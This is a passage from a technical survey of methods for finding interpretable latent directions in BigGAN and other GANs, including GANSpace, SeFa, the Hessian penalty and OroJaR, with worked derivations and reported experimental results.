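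Sampling error is too small to explain this. With a million samples, it would produce cosines of only about 0.001 between GANSpace's directions. But Härkönen and colleagues use an incremental form of PCA that processes the samples in batches, and the regression that maps the components back to z can amplify any error in them. In the worked example, a 10-degree rotation of the PCA components would give the two latent directions an absolute cosine of 0.41 instead of 0. Running GANSpace on a deeper layer, where the map from z is no longer linear, could also cause a mismatch. Comparing GANSpace's vectors directly with the eigenvectors of BigGAN-deep's first layer would show whether either explanation is right.

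### Why the components do not depend on the category

Härkönen and colleagues observed that PCA gave identical components for different categories in every case they tested. This follows from BigGAN-deep's design. As the architecture tables of Brock and colleagues show, the first layer takes the 128 latent numbers joined to the 128 numbers of the class embedding c. Its output is therefore

y = W₁z + W₂c + b

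where W₁ and W₂ are the two halves of the weight matrix. With the category fixed, W₂c is a constant. It shifts the mean μ, which PCA subtracts, and it does not appear in the covariance matrix W₁W₁ᵀ. The components must be the same for all 1,000 categories, apart from sampling error.

The rest of the design also meets the conditions of the derivation, because all of z enters the first layer. Since only 128 inputs vary, at most 128 components have any variance, although the output has 32,768 features. In the original BigGAN, only 20 latent numbers enter the first layer, so at most 20 components have any variance.

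The architecture doesn't guarantee that a direction looks the same in every category, however, because the later blocks also depend on the category and can turn the same change in first-layer features into different changes in the picture. Härkönen and colleagues found that the components for large movements had the same effect across categories, but some later components did not. A direction that makes the picture bluer may suggest winter in one category and night in another. The components are identical across categories because of the architecture, but the consistent effect of the large movements is a finding about the trained network. The same is true of SeFa, whose directions come from weights that all categories share.

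### Programmed changes without a search

Jahanian and colleagues needed a search through the whole generator to find a direction that matches a programmed shift or zoom. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues replace the search with a formula for the first layer. That layer's output is a 4×4 grid, so it already has a left and right, a top and bottom. They apply the change to this grid and expect the later layers to carry it through to the picture. Let P be the matrix that performs the change on the grid. They look for the latent vector q that minimises the average over z of

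‖D(W(z + q) + b − P(Wz + b))‖²

Here D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that leaves out cells with no correct value, such as the left column after a shift to the right. Because z has mean zero, the part that depends on z separates from the part that depends on q, and the solution is

q = (WᵀD²W)⁻¹ WᵀD²(P − I)b

This vector turns the average grid b into its shifted or zoomed version, as far as the layer allows. Suppose the grid has two cells, W is the matrix from the worked example, b = (1, 0), and the change swaps the cells. Then (P − I)b = (−1, 1) and q = (−1, 1). Adding q to any z changes the constant part of the output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it does not swap the cells of Wz, the part that varies from image to image, so the formula is correct only on average.

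For BigGAN, shifting the grid by one cell is meant to move the picture by a quarter of its width, and enlarging the grid twofold is meant to zoom in. An object detector measured changes in object size and position similar to those from Jahanian and colleagues' directions, and the formula was about 10,000 times faster to compute.

The eigenvector calculation is also fast. On the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues measured 0.33 seconds for all the principal directions, compared with 14 hours for GANSpace, 10 hours for Voynov and Babenko's method, and 40 minutes for each of Jahanian and colleagues' directions. Härkönen and colleagues, however, report only an hour and a half for GANSpace.

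They also replace the straight path with curved ones, because a long straight path leaves the usual range of z. Moving z along a circle that keeps its length constant also changes its components along the other principal directions. Their "small circle" holds all of these fixed except the one with the weakest effect. They tested zooming on BigGAN categories in which large objects tend to be centred, such as Labrador retrievers. The small circle shifted the object sideways by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other paths. It also zoomed somewhat less, to an average object area of 0.76 instead of 0.80 to 0.85.

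### When the largest effect is not a single factor

A direction with a large effect can control more than one thing. In the worked example, suppose z₁ turns a head and z₂ changes the hair. Their effects on the first layer, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine of 0.8, so moving both entries together changes the layer more than moving either alone by the same distance. SeFa's first direction therefore turns the head and changes the hair equally. SeFa's directions match the two factors only if the factors' effects on the layer are perpendicular and differ in size. If the effects are perpendicular but equally large, WᵀW is a multiple of the identity and every direction changes the layer by the same amount.

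SeFa can also miss factors that change the image too little. On a ProGAN trained on celebrity faces, Shen and Zhou found no separate SeFa direction for eyeglasses, although the classifier-based method of Shen and colleagues found one. The SeFa direction they matched to eyeglasses was the same one they matched to gender, and it also made faces older. They explain that glasses are too small a variation to meet SeFa's objective. In StyleGAN, however, SeFa directions could remove glasses from photographs.

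The size of a change at the first layer is only a rough guide to its size in the image, because later layers can amplify a small change or suppress a large one. In BigGAN-deep, z also acts through the gains and biases of every block, which a first-layer calculation leaves out.

Song, Zhang and colleagues, in *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, attribute the mixing to uneven singular values. In a trained generator these usually fall off steeply, so the first few eigenvectors account for most of the change and each tends to combine several attributes. Song and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, not on BigGAN. The problem could well occur in BigGAN too, because Brock and colleagues report that its first layer is typically one of the few whose largest singular value keeps growing during training.

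Song and colleagues' remedy is to replace the weight matrix with USVᵀ, where U and V are orthonormal and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, ten ones followed by zeros. Ten directions then have equally large effects on the layer, and the rest have none. Keeping all 512 or 1,024 directions would spread the variation so thinly that no single direction had a visible effect.

To keep U and V orthonormal while they change, each is a product of Householder reflections,

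H = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

where H mirrors the space in the plane perpendicular to h. A product of reflections is always orthonormal, so training can adjust the vectors h freely. This change would damage the generator, so Song and colleagues fine-tune it for 1% of its original number of training steps.

On StyleGAN2 faces, the FID was 4.40 afterwards, compared with 4.48 for the original generator. On StyleGAN3 pictures of whole people, it rose from 2.54 to 4.17, which they attribute partly to training with smaller batches. On the StyleGAN2 faces, the amount the image changes for a small step along the discovered directions fell from 0.227 to 0.141, which they interpret as better disentanglement. Part of this drop may reflect the smaller singular values, since a step along a weaker direction changes the image less. Their example images are more direct evidence, because the edits leave more of the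 face unchanged.

Equal singular values also prevent SeFa from singling out individual directions, because WᵀW now has ten eigenvalues of 1 and any rotation of the ten directions among themselves is an equally good solution. Rotating the retained columns of U and V together leaves the weight matrix, and therefore every generated image, unchanged. The training loss is also the same for every such rotation, so the directions found must depend on the starting point and path of the fine-tuning. Song and colleagues start from the singular vectors of the original weights, which are SeFa's directions, and this may be why the results are interpretable. The remedy also requires changing the generator, so it can't reveal directions in a frozen BigGAN.

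*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) later applied PCA on internal features to language models. It sampled 30 answers to the same prompt, averaged each answer's activations in the second-to-last layer and took the first two principal components. A second language model named each component after reading text generated at its two extremes. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched a style control that people had asked for, such as formality. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat the figure was 35.3%, because the leading components mostly reflected the text's structure instead of its style.

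## Directions with large or orthogonal effects across the whole network

SeFa can work from the weights alone because the first layer is linear, so its Jacobian is the same matrix W at every z. The Jacobian J of the whole generator changes with z, so a method that measures effects on the output image has to sample many points and check whether directions found at one still work at the others.

### Local directions and curved paths

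Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, took this approach two years before GANSpace and SeFa. At a given z, they compute the eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on of JᵀJ, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The vector v₁ is thus the direction with the largest effect, and v₂ is the strongest direction perpendicular to it. The changes in the picture are perpendicular too:

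(Jvᵢ)ᵀ(Jvⱼ) = vᵢᵀJᵀJvⱼ = λⱼvᵢᵀvⱼ = 0

Conversely, if a full set of orthogonal directions has orthogonal effects, the directions must be eigenvectors of JᵀJ. So around a single z, looking for large effects and looking for orthogonal effects lead to the same directions.

Ramesh and colleagues edit a picture by taking a small step along the k-th eigenvector of JᵀJ, recomputing JᵀJ at the new point and stepping again, so the path bends. In a GAN trained on celebrity faces, they followed the first eigenvector from four starting points. One path turned the head, another changed the gender, another the hair length and the last the hair colour. Each path tended to change only one or two attributes at a time, but the first eigenvector did not control the same attributes across the latent space.

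Their remedy was to train GANs with a penalty that pushes the first k eigenvectors of JᵀJ onto the first k coordinate axes. The penalty estimates these eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by JᵀJ and rescaling them, which doesn't require storing J. On pictures of simple white shapes, a linear classifier then used the change in the latent vector to predict which factor had changed. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 73.5% for InfoGAN and 99.2% for β-VAE, a type of autoencoder. On faces, the separation was incomplete. With 16 eigenvectors aligned, axes 1 to 3 all changed hair darkness and axes 4 to 6 all changed the smile.

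### Two different matrices called the Hessian

*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) applied the same idea to large pretrained GANs, including BigGAN. What the paper calls the Hessian is a distance Hessian, a single matrix for the whole image that holds the second derivatives of the squared distance between two images. The Hessian penalty instead uses output Hessians, each of which holds the second derivatives of one pixel.

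Although it is a second derivative, the distance Hessian depends only on the first derivatives of the generator. Fix a reference point z₀ and take half the squared distance, f(z) = ½‖G(z) − G(z₀)‖². Differentiating twice gives

JᵀJ + Σ (xₚ(z) − xₚ(z₀)) Hₚ, summed over all pixels p

where xₚ is the value of pixel p and Hₚ is its output Hessian. At z = z₀ every difference xₚ(z) − xₚ(z₀) is zero, so the output Hessians drop out and only JᵀJ remains.

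In the toy generator x₁ = 4z₁ + z₁z₂, x₂ = 3z₂, the output Hessians are constant, but the distance Hessian varies with z. It is diagonal at the origin, with entries 16 and 9, and has rows (36, 6) and (6, 10) at z = (1, 2). Its top eigenvector lies along the first coordinate axis at the origin and about 12 degrees from that axis at (1, 2).

Either matrix can be zero when the other is not. A linear generator Wz has output Hessians of zero and a distance Hessian of WᵀW. At the origin, a generator whose only pixel is z₁z₂ has a nonzero output Hessian but a distance Hessian of zero, because no small step changes the pixel to first order.

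### LPIPS, a distance closer to human judgement

Squared pixel differences are a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. Wang and Ponce therefore use LPIPS, a distance that *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) builds from a network trained to recognise objects. LPIPS passes both pictures through the network. At each position in several layers, it rescales each picture's feature vector to length 1, multiplies each feature by a weight, and takes the squared distance between the two resulting vectors. It then averages these distances over positions and sums over layers.

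Zhang and colleagues tested such distances on 484,000 human judgements. For most of these, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Before any tuning of the weights, distances based on three recognition networks agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

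Because LPIPS is a squared distance between features, the distance Hessian still has the form JᵀJ, but J is now the Jacobian of the features with respect to z. The choice of distance mattered little for image generators. Wang and Ponce recomputed the matrix at 100 BigGAN latent vectors using squared pixel differences, and its entries had an average correlation of 0.97 with those of the LPIPS version. For a generator of sound waves, two different distances gave a correlation of only 0.53.

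### How unevenly BigGAN responds

Each eigenvalue of the distance Hessian measures how strongly its direction changes the picture. In the generators that Wang and Ponce examined, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Because eigenvalues measure squared distance, a direction whose eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another's needs a step about a thousand times longer to change the picture as much, assuming the local approximation holds that far.

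The BigGAN experiments used the 256-pixel BigGAN-deep, which takes 128 latent numbers and 128 class-embedding numbers as input. The table lists how many eigenvectors account for a given share of the sum of all eigenvalues.

| Numbers that vary | How many | 99% of the sum | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z and class embedding | 256 | 10 | 53 | 149 |
| z only | 128 | 29 | 88 | 120 |
| Class embedding only | 128 | 8 | 38 | 98 |

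The response to z alone is less concentrated than the response to all 256 numbers, but fewer than a quarter of the directions in z still account for 99% of the response. The strongest eigenvectors in z changed head direction, size and how close the subject appeared. Weaker ones changed the background and shading or made slight changes to individual pixels.

This unevenness is easy to miss because random directions hide it. The rate of change along a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues:

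vᵀHv / vᵀv = Σ cᵢλᵢ

Here H is the distance Hessian, and cᵢ is the squared cosine between v and the i-th eigenvector. Wang and Ponce show that, for a latent vector with n entries, the variance of this rate across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. Suppose 10 of 128 eigenvalues are 100 and the other 118 are 0.01. Random directions then have an average rate of 7.8, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Almost all random directions would change the picture at a moderate rate, although no eigenvector does.

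The coordinate axes can hide the fact that many latent directions barely change the image. ProGAN's latent entries were about equally active until training with the Hessian penalty switched some of them off. But Wang and Ponce point out that rotating an ordinary generator's latent space onto the eigenvectors also produces many axes that do almost nothing. The penalty's apparent effect on the generator may therefore be partly a change in how the latent space lines up with its axes.

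### Agreement between positions

A single set of straight directions is useful only if the distance Hessian is similar at different points. To test this, Wang and Ponce took the Hessian's eigenvectors uᵢ at one latent vector and computed their strengths at another as uᵢᵀHuᵢ, where H is the Hessian at the second point. They then correlated these strengths with the eigenvalues of H. In the toy generator, the eigenvectors from the origin have strengths of 36 and 10 at (1, 2), where the eigenvalues are 37.3 and 8.7, so they are still nearly the strongest and weakest directions there.

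For BigGAN, the logarithms of the directions' strengths had an average correlation of 0.934 over pairs of 1,000 points, using all 256 input numbers, not z alone. On the original scale the correlation was 0.658. The logarithm gives every order of magnitude equal weight, so the higher figure mainly shows that directions that are strong at one point tend to be strong elsewhere, and likewise for weak ones. The lower figure depends mostly on the few largest eigenvalues, which agree less well between points.

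Even a perfect correlation would not mean that each eigenvector stays the same across the latent space. If two eigenvalues are equal, rotating their eigenvectors into each other doesn't change the correlation. Wang and Ponce designed the measure this way because such eigenvectors are unstable. Their result is compatible with that of Ramesh and colleagues, whose first eigenvector turned the head from one starting point and changed the hair from another, because the set of strong directions can be shared across the latent space while the individual directions within it mix.

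The matrices from different points agreed well enough for Wang and Ponce to average them and use the eigenvectors of the average as one set of directions for the whole latent space.

Wang and Ponce also examined why the eigenvalues are uneven. The generator's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so their amplifications multiply. If two layers both stretch one direction threefold and leave another unchanged, the overall factors are 9 and 1, but if the second layer stretches the other direction instead, both factors are 3. In BigGAN, later layers strongly amplified the top eigenvectors of the early layers. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, this alignment disappeared and the eigenvalues became more even. The alignment helps explain why GANSpace and SeFa find useful directions from the first layer alone, even though their calculations don't include later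 layers.

### The near-null space

Many other directions hardly change the image. Wang and Ponce call the span of these directions a perceptually "null" space, although the changes are small, not zero. If v lies in this space, G(z + v) ≈ G(z), so for any interpretable direction u there are many directions u + v with almost the same effect.

Suppose u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, where u turns the dog and v has no visible effect. Then (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also perpendicular unit vectors, yet both turn the dog the same way. A step of 4.2 along either one has the same effect as a step of 3 along u. Among directions that produce the same change, Wang and Ponce suggest treating the one that produces it with the shortest step as the purest.

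The example shows that two methods can find the same effect even when the cosine between their directions is low, although a cosine near 1 does indicate the same effect, at least for moderate steps. It also shows that a single method can return perpendicular columns that produce the same effect.

### Where the directions of earlier methods lie

Wang and Ponce compared their eigenvectors with the directions that Peebles and colleagues published for the 128-pixel BigGAN. They define a direction's power in a set of eigenvectors as the share of its squared length that lies in their span. A random direction in a 120-dimensional space has an expected power of 10/120, or about 0.08, in the top ten eigenvectors.

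Three of the golden retriever directions had powers of 0.998, 0.964 and 0.990 in the top ten, and all but one of the published directions exceeded 0.95. The columns that Peebles and colleagues had not found interpretable averaged 0.103, close to chance. One possible reason is that directions with almost no effect on the picture also have almost no interactions, so the penalty barely moves those columns from their random start.

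A high power in the top ten eigenvectors mostly shows that a direction has a large effect, which any direction chosen by eye from pictures is likely to have. Matches with single eigenvectors are more informative, because a random mixture of ten strong directions would rarely match one of them closely. The three golden retriever directions had powers of 0.988, 0.499 and 0.852 on their best-matching eigenvectors. Wang and Ponce attribute weaker matches to eigenvalues that are close together, such as 8.3 and 7.4, because their eigenvectors easily mix.

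Wang and Ponce's Hessian penalty search took 50 rounds of 40 minutes each, or about 33 hours. On the same kind of graphics card, computing the distance Hessian took 12 seconds per point, and 5 to 50 points were usually enough, for a total of 1 to 10 minutes.

The detailed results for Voynov and Babenko's method come from a ProGAN trained on faces, not from BigGAN. Every direction they had labelled changed the picture faster than random directions did. Each direction lined up with one to three of the top 60 eigenvectors, out of 512, more closely than chance would explain, and three directions lined up with the same eigenvector. Removing the parts of each direction outside the top 60 eigenvectors left the edits looking almost the same, as the idea of equivalent directions predicts. Keeping only the one to three matching eigenvectors altered the edits more, but the labelled effect seemed to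 remain.

### What viewers noticed

Wang and Ponce also tested their directions on 185 online participants, using pictures from BigGAN, ProGAN and two StyleGAN2 generators. Each participant saw five pictures changed along the same direction. Each direction was one of the top ten eigenvectors, one of the bottom ten, or a random direction perpendicular to the top fifteen. The steps along the top eigenvectors were 5 to 10 times shorter than those along the other directions.

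| | Top ten | Random, outside the top fifteen | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Estimated size of the change | 70.3% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Similarity across the five pictures (1 to 9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change (1 to 9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The top eigenvectors produced the largest changes despite the shorter steps, and the most consistent ones by a small margin. But participants found them no easier to describe than the random directions (P = 0.5), which are mixtures of moderately strong directions. The eigenvalues separate directions with visible effects from those without, but the test gives only weak support for using the size of an effect as a guide to interpretability.

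### OroJaR: penalising overlapping effects

*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* turns the condition of perpendicular effects into a penalty, OroJaR, that can be used to train a generator or to search a frozen one. Write jᵢ for the i-th column of the Jacobian, which is the change in the output per unit of zᵢ. The penalty is

L_J = Σ (jᵢᵀjⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j

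It sums the squared off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ, across all the layers it is applied to. It adds the products jᵢjⱼ over all pixels before squaring, whereas the Hessian penalty treats each pixel separately, so overlaps in one part of the picture can cancel overlaps of the opposite sign elsewhere.

The columns need not have equal lengths. If they were both perpendicular and equally long, every set of perpendicular directions would meet the condition, just as SeFa doesn't single out any directions when its eigenvalues are equal. StyleGAN2's training includes a term that pushes its Jacobian towards perpendicular columns of equal length, but Wang and Ponce found that its eigenvalues were still very uneven. They suggest that the term has little effect because it evens out the rates of change along random directions, which already differ little.

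Like LatentCLR's loss, OroJaR can detect when two directions are the sum and difference of two factors, if the factors' effects are perpendicular but differ in size. In a linear generator, the Hessian penalty is zero for every such mixture. OroJaR's penalty is also zero if the two perpendicular effects are equally large.

The estimator uses the same trick as the Hessian penalty. For a vector v of random signs,

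Var(‖Jv‖²) = 2 Σ (jᵢᵀjⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j

and a first difference approximates Jv:

Jv ≈ [G(z + εv) − G(z)] / ε, with ε = 0.1

In the toy generator at (1, 2), the columns of the Jacobian J are (6, 0) and (1, 3). For v = (1, 1), Jv is (7, 3), with a squared length of 58. For v = (1, −1), Jv is (5, −3), with a squared length of 34. The variance of the two squared lengths is 144, which equals twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ, 2 × (36 + 36). Using two vectors v takes three evaluations of the generator, compared with five for the Hessian penalty.

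On a frozen BigGAN, the search keeps the columns of A orthonormal, as the Hessian penalty search does. The paper does not spell out what the search looks for, but it follows from the chain rule. The Jacobian along the columns of A is JA, so the penalty on the picture is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of AᵀJᵀJA. At a single z, the penalty is zero when the columns are eigenvectors of JᵀJ. Over many z, the search looks for the rotation that comes closest to diagonalising all the distance Hessians at once, with pixel distance in place of LPIPS. Wang and Ponce instead average the matrices and then find the eigenvectors of the average. The two procedures agree if the matrices share their eigenvectors, and both reduce to SeFa on the first layer alone.

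This constraint is much looser than the Hessian penalty's. It applies to one matrix per image instead of one for every pixel value, and that matrix has exactly as many distinct off-diagonal entries as a rotation has free angles.

When ProGAN was trained with the OroJaR penalty, one latent entry controlled the colour of the left-hand object in the CLEVR-Complex scenes, whereas with the Hessian penalty the colours of both objects changed together. When the generator had only three entries for four factors, OroJaR separated the two positions but still mixed shape with colour.

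### Orthogonal effects do not imply a diagonal Hessian

*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* also claims that OroJaR indirectly makes the output Hessians diagonal, and regularises them more strongly than the Hessian penalty does. The argument approximates the mixed derivative ∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ by finite differences and writes its squared length as a combination of four dot products between a Jacobian column jᵢ and a column jⱼ, divided by the product of the two step sizes. OroJaR sets the dot product to zero when both columns come from the same point. The paper argues that if the columns change smoothly, the dot products between columns from neighbouring points must also be close to zero.

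They are, but the division by two small steps can make their combination large. Polar coordinates are a simple counterexample. Let the latent entries be r and θ and the two pixels

(r cos θ, r sin θ)

Suppose a generator maps r and θ to two pixels with values r cos θ and r sin θ. The columns of its Jacobian are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ). Their dot product is zero at every point, so the OroJaR penalty is zero. But the mixed derivative is (−sin θ, cos θ), which has length 1 everywhere, so at every point the Hessian penalty is nonzero for at least one pixel.

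The paper's formula shows where the argument fails. At r = 1, with steps of 0.1 in both entries, the four dot products are 0.1098, 0.0998, 0 and 0. The formula subtracts the second from the first, which leaves about 0.01. Dividing by 0.1 × 0.1 gives 1, the correct squared length.

The example also describes a common situation in pictures, with r as the overall brightness. As θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the light moves from the first pixel to the second while the total squared brightness stays the same. The two columns of the Jacobian are also perpendicular for any picture of the form r · s(t), where t moves an object across a black background without changing the total squared brightness of s. OroJaR therefore accepts brightness and position as separate directions, as most people would. The Hessian penalty on pixels rejects them, just as it rejects brightness and shape.

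The reverse also fails. The map

(z₁ + z₂, z₂)

is linear, so its Hessian penalty is zero, but its Jacobian has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 1. OroJaR penalises it because both entries change the first pixel.

Neither condition implies the other, so mathematics alone does not explain why the two searches found nearly the same rotation and nose directions in BigGAN. Wang and Ponce's comparison suggests that the reason is specific to this generator, where a few strong eigenvectors stand out across the latent space and both searches find them.

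## What the directions control in BigGAN

The rotation and nose directions from the two searches are a small part of what researchers have found in BigGAN. The table sorts the published effects by type. "Programmed edits" are the directions of Jahanian and colleagues, "first-layer formula" is the calculation by Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues, and "reconstructor" is the method of Voynov and Babenko.

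| Type | Effect | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Zoom | Programmed edits, first-layer formula, reconstructor, GANSpace, Hessian penalty, OroJaR, LatentCLR |
| Geometry | Rotation | Programmed edits, reconstructor, GANSpace, Hessian penalty, OroJaR, LatentCLR |
| Geometry | Shift | Programmed edits, first-layer formula, GANSpace |
| Geometry | Nose shape | Hessian penalty, OroJaR |
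| Geometry | Sitting or standing | LatentCLR |
| Colour and light | Brightness, redness | Programmed edits |
| Colour and light | Lighting, colour filters | Single entries of z |
| Colour and light | Day and night | GANSpace, LatentCLR |
| Colour and light | Greyscale | Hessian penalty |
| Colour and light | Contrast | LatentCLR |
| Texture | Grass | Reconstructor, GANSpace |
| Texture | Clouds, season | GANSpace |
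| Background | Removal | Reconstructor, LatentCLR, single entries of z |
| Background | Blur | Reconstructor, singular vectors of the weights |

Almost every method finds zoom and rotation, but no other effect is reported for more than three methods. This is partly because researchers publish their best examples, so a method may well have found effects that the table does not list for it.

### Human ratings and the coordinate axes

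Voynov and Babenko asked eleven assessors to judge three sets of directions in the 128-pixel BigGAN and sort the interpretable ones into geometry, colour and texture. Background blur counted as texture.

| | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged interpretable | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Share of these: geometry | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Share of these: colour | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
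| Share of these: texture | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The coordinate axes did almost as well as the learned directions and require no search. The gap of 0.03 amounts to about four directions in 120. Training increased the number of geometric directions but reduced the number of colour directions by nearly as much. Out of 120 coordinate axes, about 13 had an interpretable effect on geometry, 36 on colour and 30 on texture, compared with about 37, 17 and 29 for the same number of learned directions.

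In the three other generators that Voynov and Babenko tested, the axes scored no better than random directions. This is expected of a plain GAN, because nothing in its design distinguishes an axis from any other direction.

The original BigGAN is different because skip-z cuts z into chunks of 20. An entry in a later chunk changes only the gains and biases of one block. A gain multiplies a feature by the same number at every position in the grid, and a bias adds the same number everywhere. Such an entry can strengthen a colour or a texture across the picture, but it cannot directly move an object. A random direction changes all six chunks. A step of 6 along it moves each chunk by about 2.4 (6/√6), so the layout, colours and textures change together. The most visible of these changes is often the size of the object, which may be why every interpretable random direction in the geometry group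 was a zoom.

Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, measured which parts of z control geometry in a BigGAN that splits z into six parts. They moved or enlarged a generated picture in small steps, searched for the latent vector that best reproduced each altered picture, and fitted a single direction to the resulting paths. The directions for position and size lay mainly in the part that enters the first layer. That part holds 20 of the 120 entries, or 17%, which agrees with the ratings, where 17% of the interpretable axes changed geometry. The match may be a coincidence, because Voynov and Babenko do not say which axes these were.

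Skip-z also accounts for how the directions learned by Peebles and colleagues compared with single entries of z. Some entries that feed the deeper layers controlled lighting, colour filtering and background removal better than any learned direction. The Hessian penalty search starts from a random rotation, in which every column mixes all six chunks. To recover an axis from a late chunk, a column would have to lose its components along the 100 entries outside that chunk, and the penalty does little to remove them if the effects involved are faint. The learned direction did better for the rotation of golden retrievers, which entry z₁₁ from the first chunk partly controls.

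The chunks would not explain an advantage of the axes over other directions in the same chunk, because each block multiplies its 20 latent numbers by a weight matrix, which does not favour the axes. If random directions confined to one chunk also scored about 0.66, the score would be due to the chunk and not to the axes. Voynov and Babenko did not run this comparison.

### Restricting an edit to some layers

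BigGAN-deep does not cut z into chunks, but GANSpace's layer-wise edits achieve a similar separation. Härkönen and colleagues give these settings for the 512-pixel model, where input 0 is the first linear layer and inputs 1 to 14 are the residual blocks:

| Effect | Principal component | Inputs that receive the edited vector |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0 | All |
| Zoom | 6 | All |
| Day to night | 37 | 6 to 14 |
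| Clouds | 54 | 6 to 14 |
| Season | 62 | 3 to 14 |
| Grass | 64 | 6 to 9 |

The two geometric edits use early components and act on every layer. Härkönen and colleagues found that, in every generator they studied, only about the first 20 components changed the layout or viewpoint. The other four edits skip the first layer, so they act only through gains and biases, as the later chunks do in the original BigGAN.

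Replacing the whole latent vector from an early layer onwards altered the entire picture, while replacing it from a later layer onwards made smaller, more local changes. The same replacement affected the colour and texture of a dog and a church in similar ways.

### Background removal as a source of training data

Because Voynov and Babenko's background direction turns only the background white, the edited picture shows which pixels belong to the object. They average the three colour channels of each pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and label it as follows:

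pixel p belongs to the object if G(z + h)ₚ < 0.95

Here h is the step along the background direction. A pixel with channel values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 averages 0.8 and counts as object, while a pixel that averages 0.98 counts as background, so a pure white patch on a dog would also count as background.

They used these masks to train a saliency detector, a network that marks the main object in a photograph. The steps were:

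1. Run a standard ImageNet classifier on the unlabelled photographs of the target dataset, and note its five most probable categories for each one.
2. Keep the quarter of the 1,000 categories that come up most often.
3. Generate pictures from these categories with their masks, and discard masks that cover less than 5% or more than half of the picture.
4. Train a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, to predict the mask from the unedited picture.

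On ECSSD, a standard benchmark, the detector had a mean absolute error of 0.099. This is the average difference between the predicted value at a pixel and the true value, which is 0 or 1, so a detector that predicted 0.5 everywhere would score 0.5. The detector needed no hand-drawn outlines of objects, and in 2020 its result was competitive with other methods that used only category labels for whole images.

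The result is also a harder test of the direction than hand-picked images, because one direction had to produce usable masks across some 250 categories. If the direction had often damaged the objects or left parts of the background in place, the detector would have learned those errors. Voynov and Babenko did not try the same procedure with a single entry of z, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to the result.

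### The same direction in other categories

Many directions found in one category also work in others. Härkönen and colleagues computed their components on huskies and applied them to lighthouses, castles and barns. Shift and zoom worked on all of them, as did two later components that add clouds and night-time lighting. Yüksel and colleagues trained LatentCLR only on the bulbul. Its directions could zoom in on a trench coat, rotate a goose, add greenery to a castle and remove the background behind a teapot. The direction that made the bulbul sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up.

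Directions trained on other categories had more specific effects, such as changing a husky's tongue, the lettuce in a cheeseburger or the shape of a necklace. A search on birds is unlikely to find these directions, so the choice of category limits what a search can find.

An experiment in the original BigGAN paper suggests why geometry transfers better than colour between categories. Brock and colleagues kept z fixed while moving gradually from one category to another. The pose often stayed the same, but whether the picture was grey depended on the combination of z and category. The greyscale direction that Peebles and colleagues found for churches therefore might not turn a dog grey. Similarly, the GANSpace component that adds blue makes some categories look like winter and others like night.

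Jahanian and colleagues applied each of their directions to every category. Moving along the redness direction recoloured a jellyfish, but a goldfinch stayed yellow. A red sports car could turn blue, but a fire engine could not. Brightening turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one, while the Alps only changed from night to day. The difference within each pair, measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS over 200 images per category, was far too large to be chance. The researchers attribute this to ImageNet, which shows sports cars in many colours and fire engines almost always in red.

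### Side effects

BigGAN directions that rotate a dog often open its mouth too. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two may go together in the training portraits. When Yüksel and colleagues compared methods on huskies, GANSpace's rotation direction tended to show more of the tongue, and its zoom direction tended to add background objects. Their own directions did this less, but they chose the pictures themselves and compared only one category.

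Enlarging an object typically also pulls it towards the centre of the frame. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues explain that in many datasets small objects appear anywhere in the frame, but large ones are nearly always in the centre. Their small-circle path largely prevented this shift, so the generator could make large objects away from the centre, and the straight direction had caused the problem. But if the training photographs hardly ever show a dog in profile with its mouth shut, the generator may have no good version of that picture, and then no choice of direction can separate turning the dog from opening its mouth.

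### Why strong steps fail

Jahanian and colleagues describe two ways a long step along a direction can fail. The image may stop changing, as when they zoomed in on a Persian cat and it stopped growing at a certain size, however far they moved. The image may also stop looking real, as it did when they zoomed out on the same cat. Some changes hardly worked at all. For example, they could not rotate a pizza.

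They used an object detector to measure the limits. Shifting could move the most common position of the object's centre from the middle of the frame to about 0.3 or 0.7 of its width or height. Shifting vertically by more than 150 pixels, or zooming in or out by more than a factor of eight, gave unrealistic images. For shift and zoom, each further step changed the picture less than the one before, while colour and rotation changed at a steady rate.

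To find out whether the training data set these limits, they compared categories. For each one they measured how much a property, such as the size of the object, varied among the real photographs. Then they measured how far the direction could push the same property in generated images:

Δμ = (average after a large positive step) − (average after an equally large negative step)

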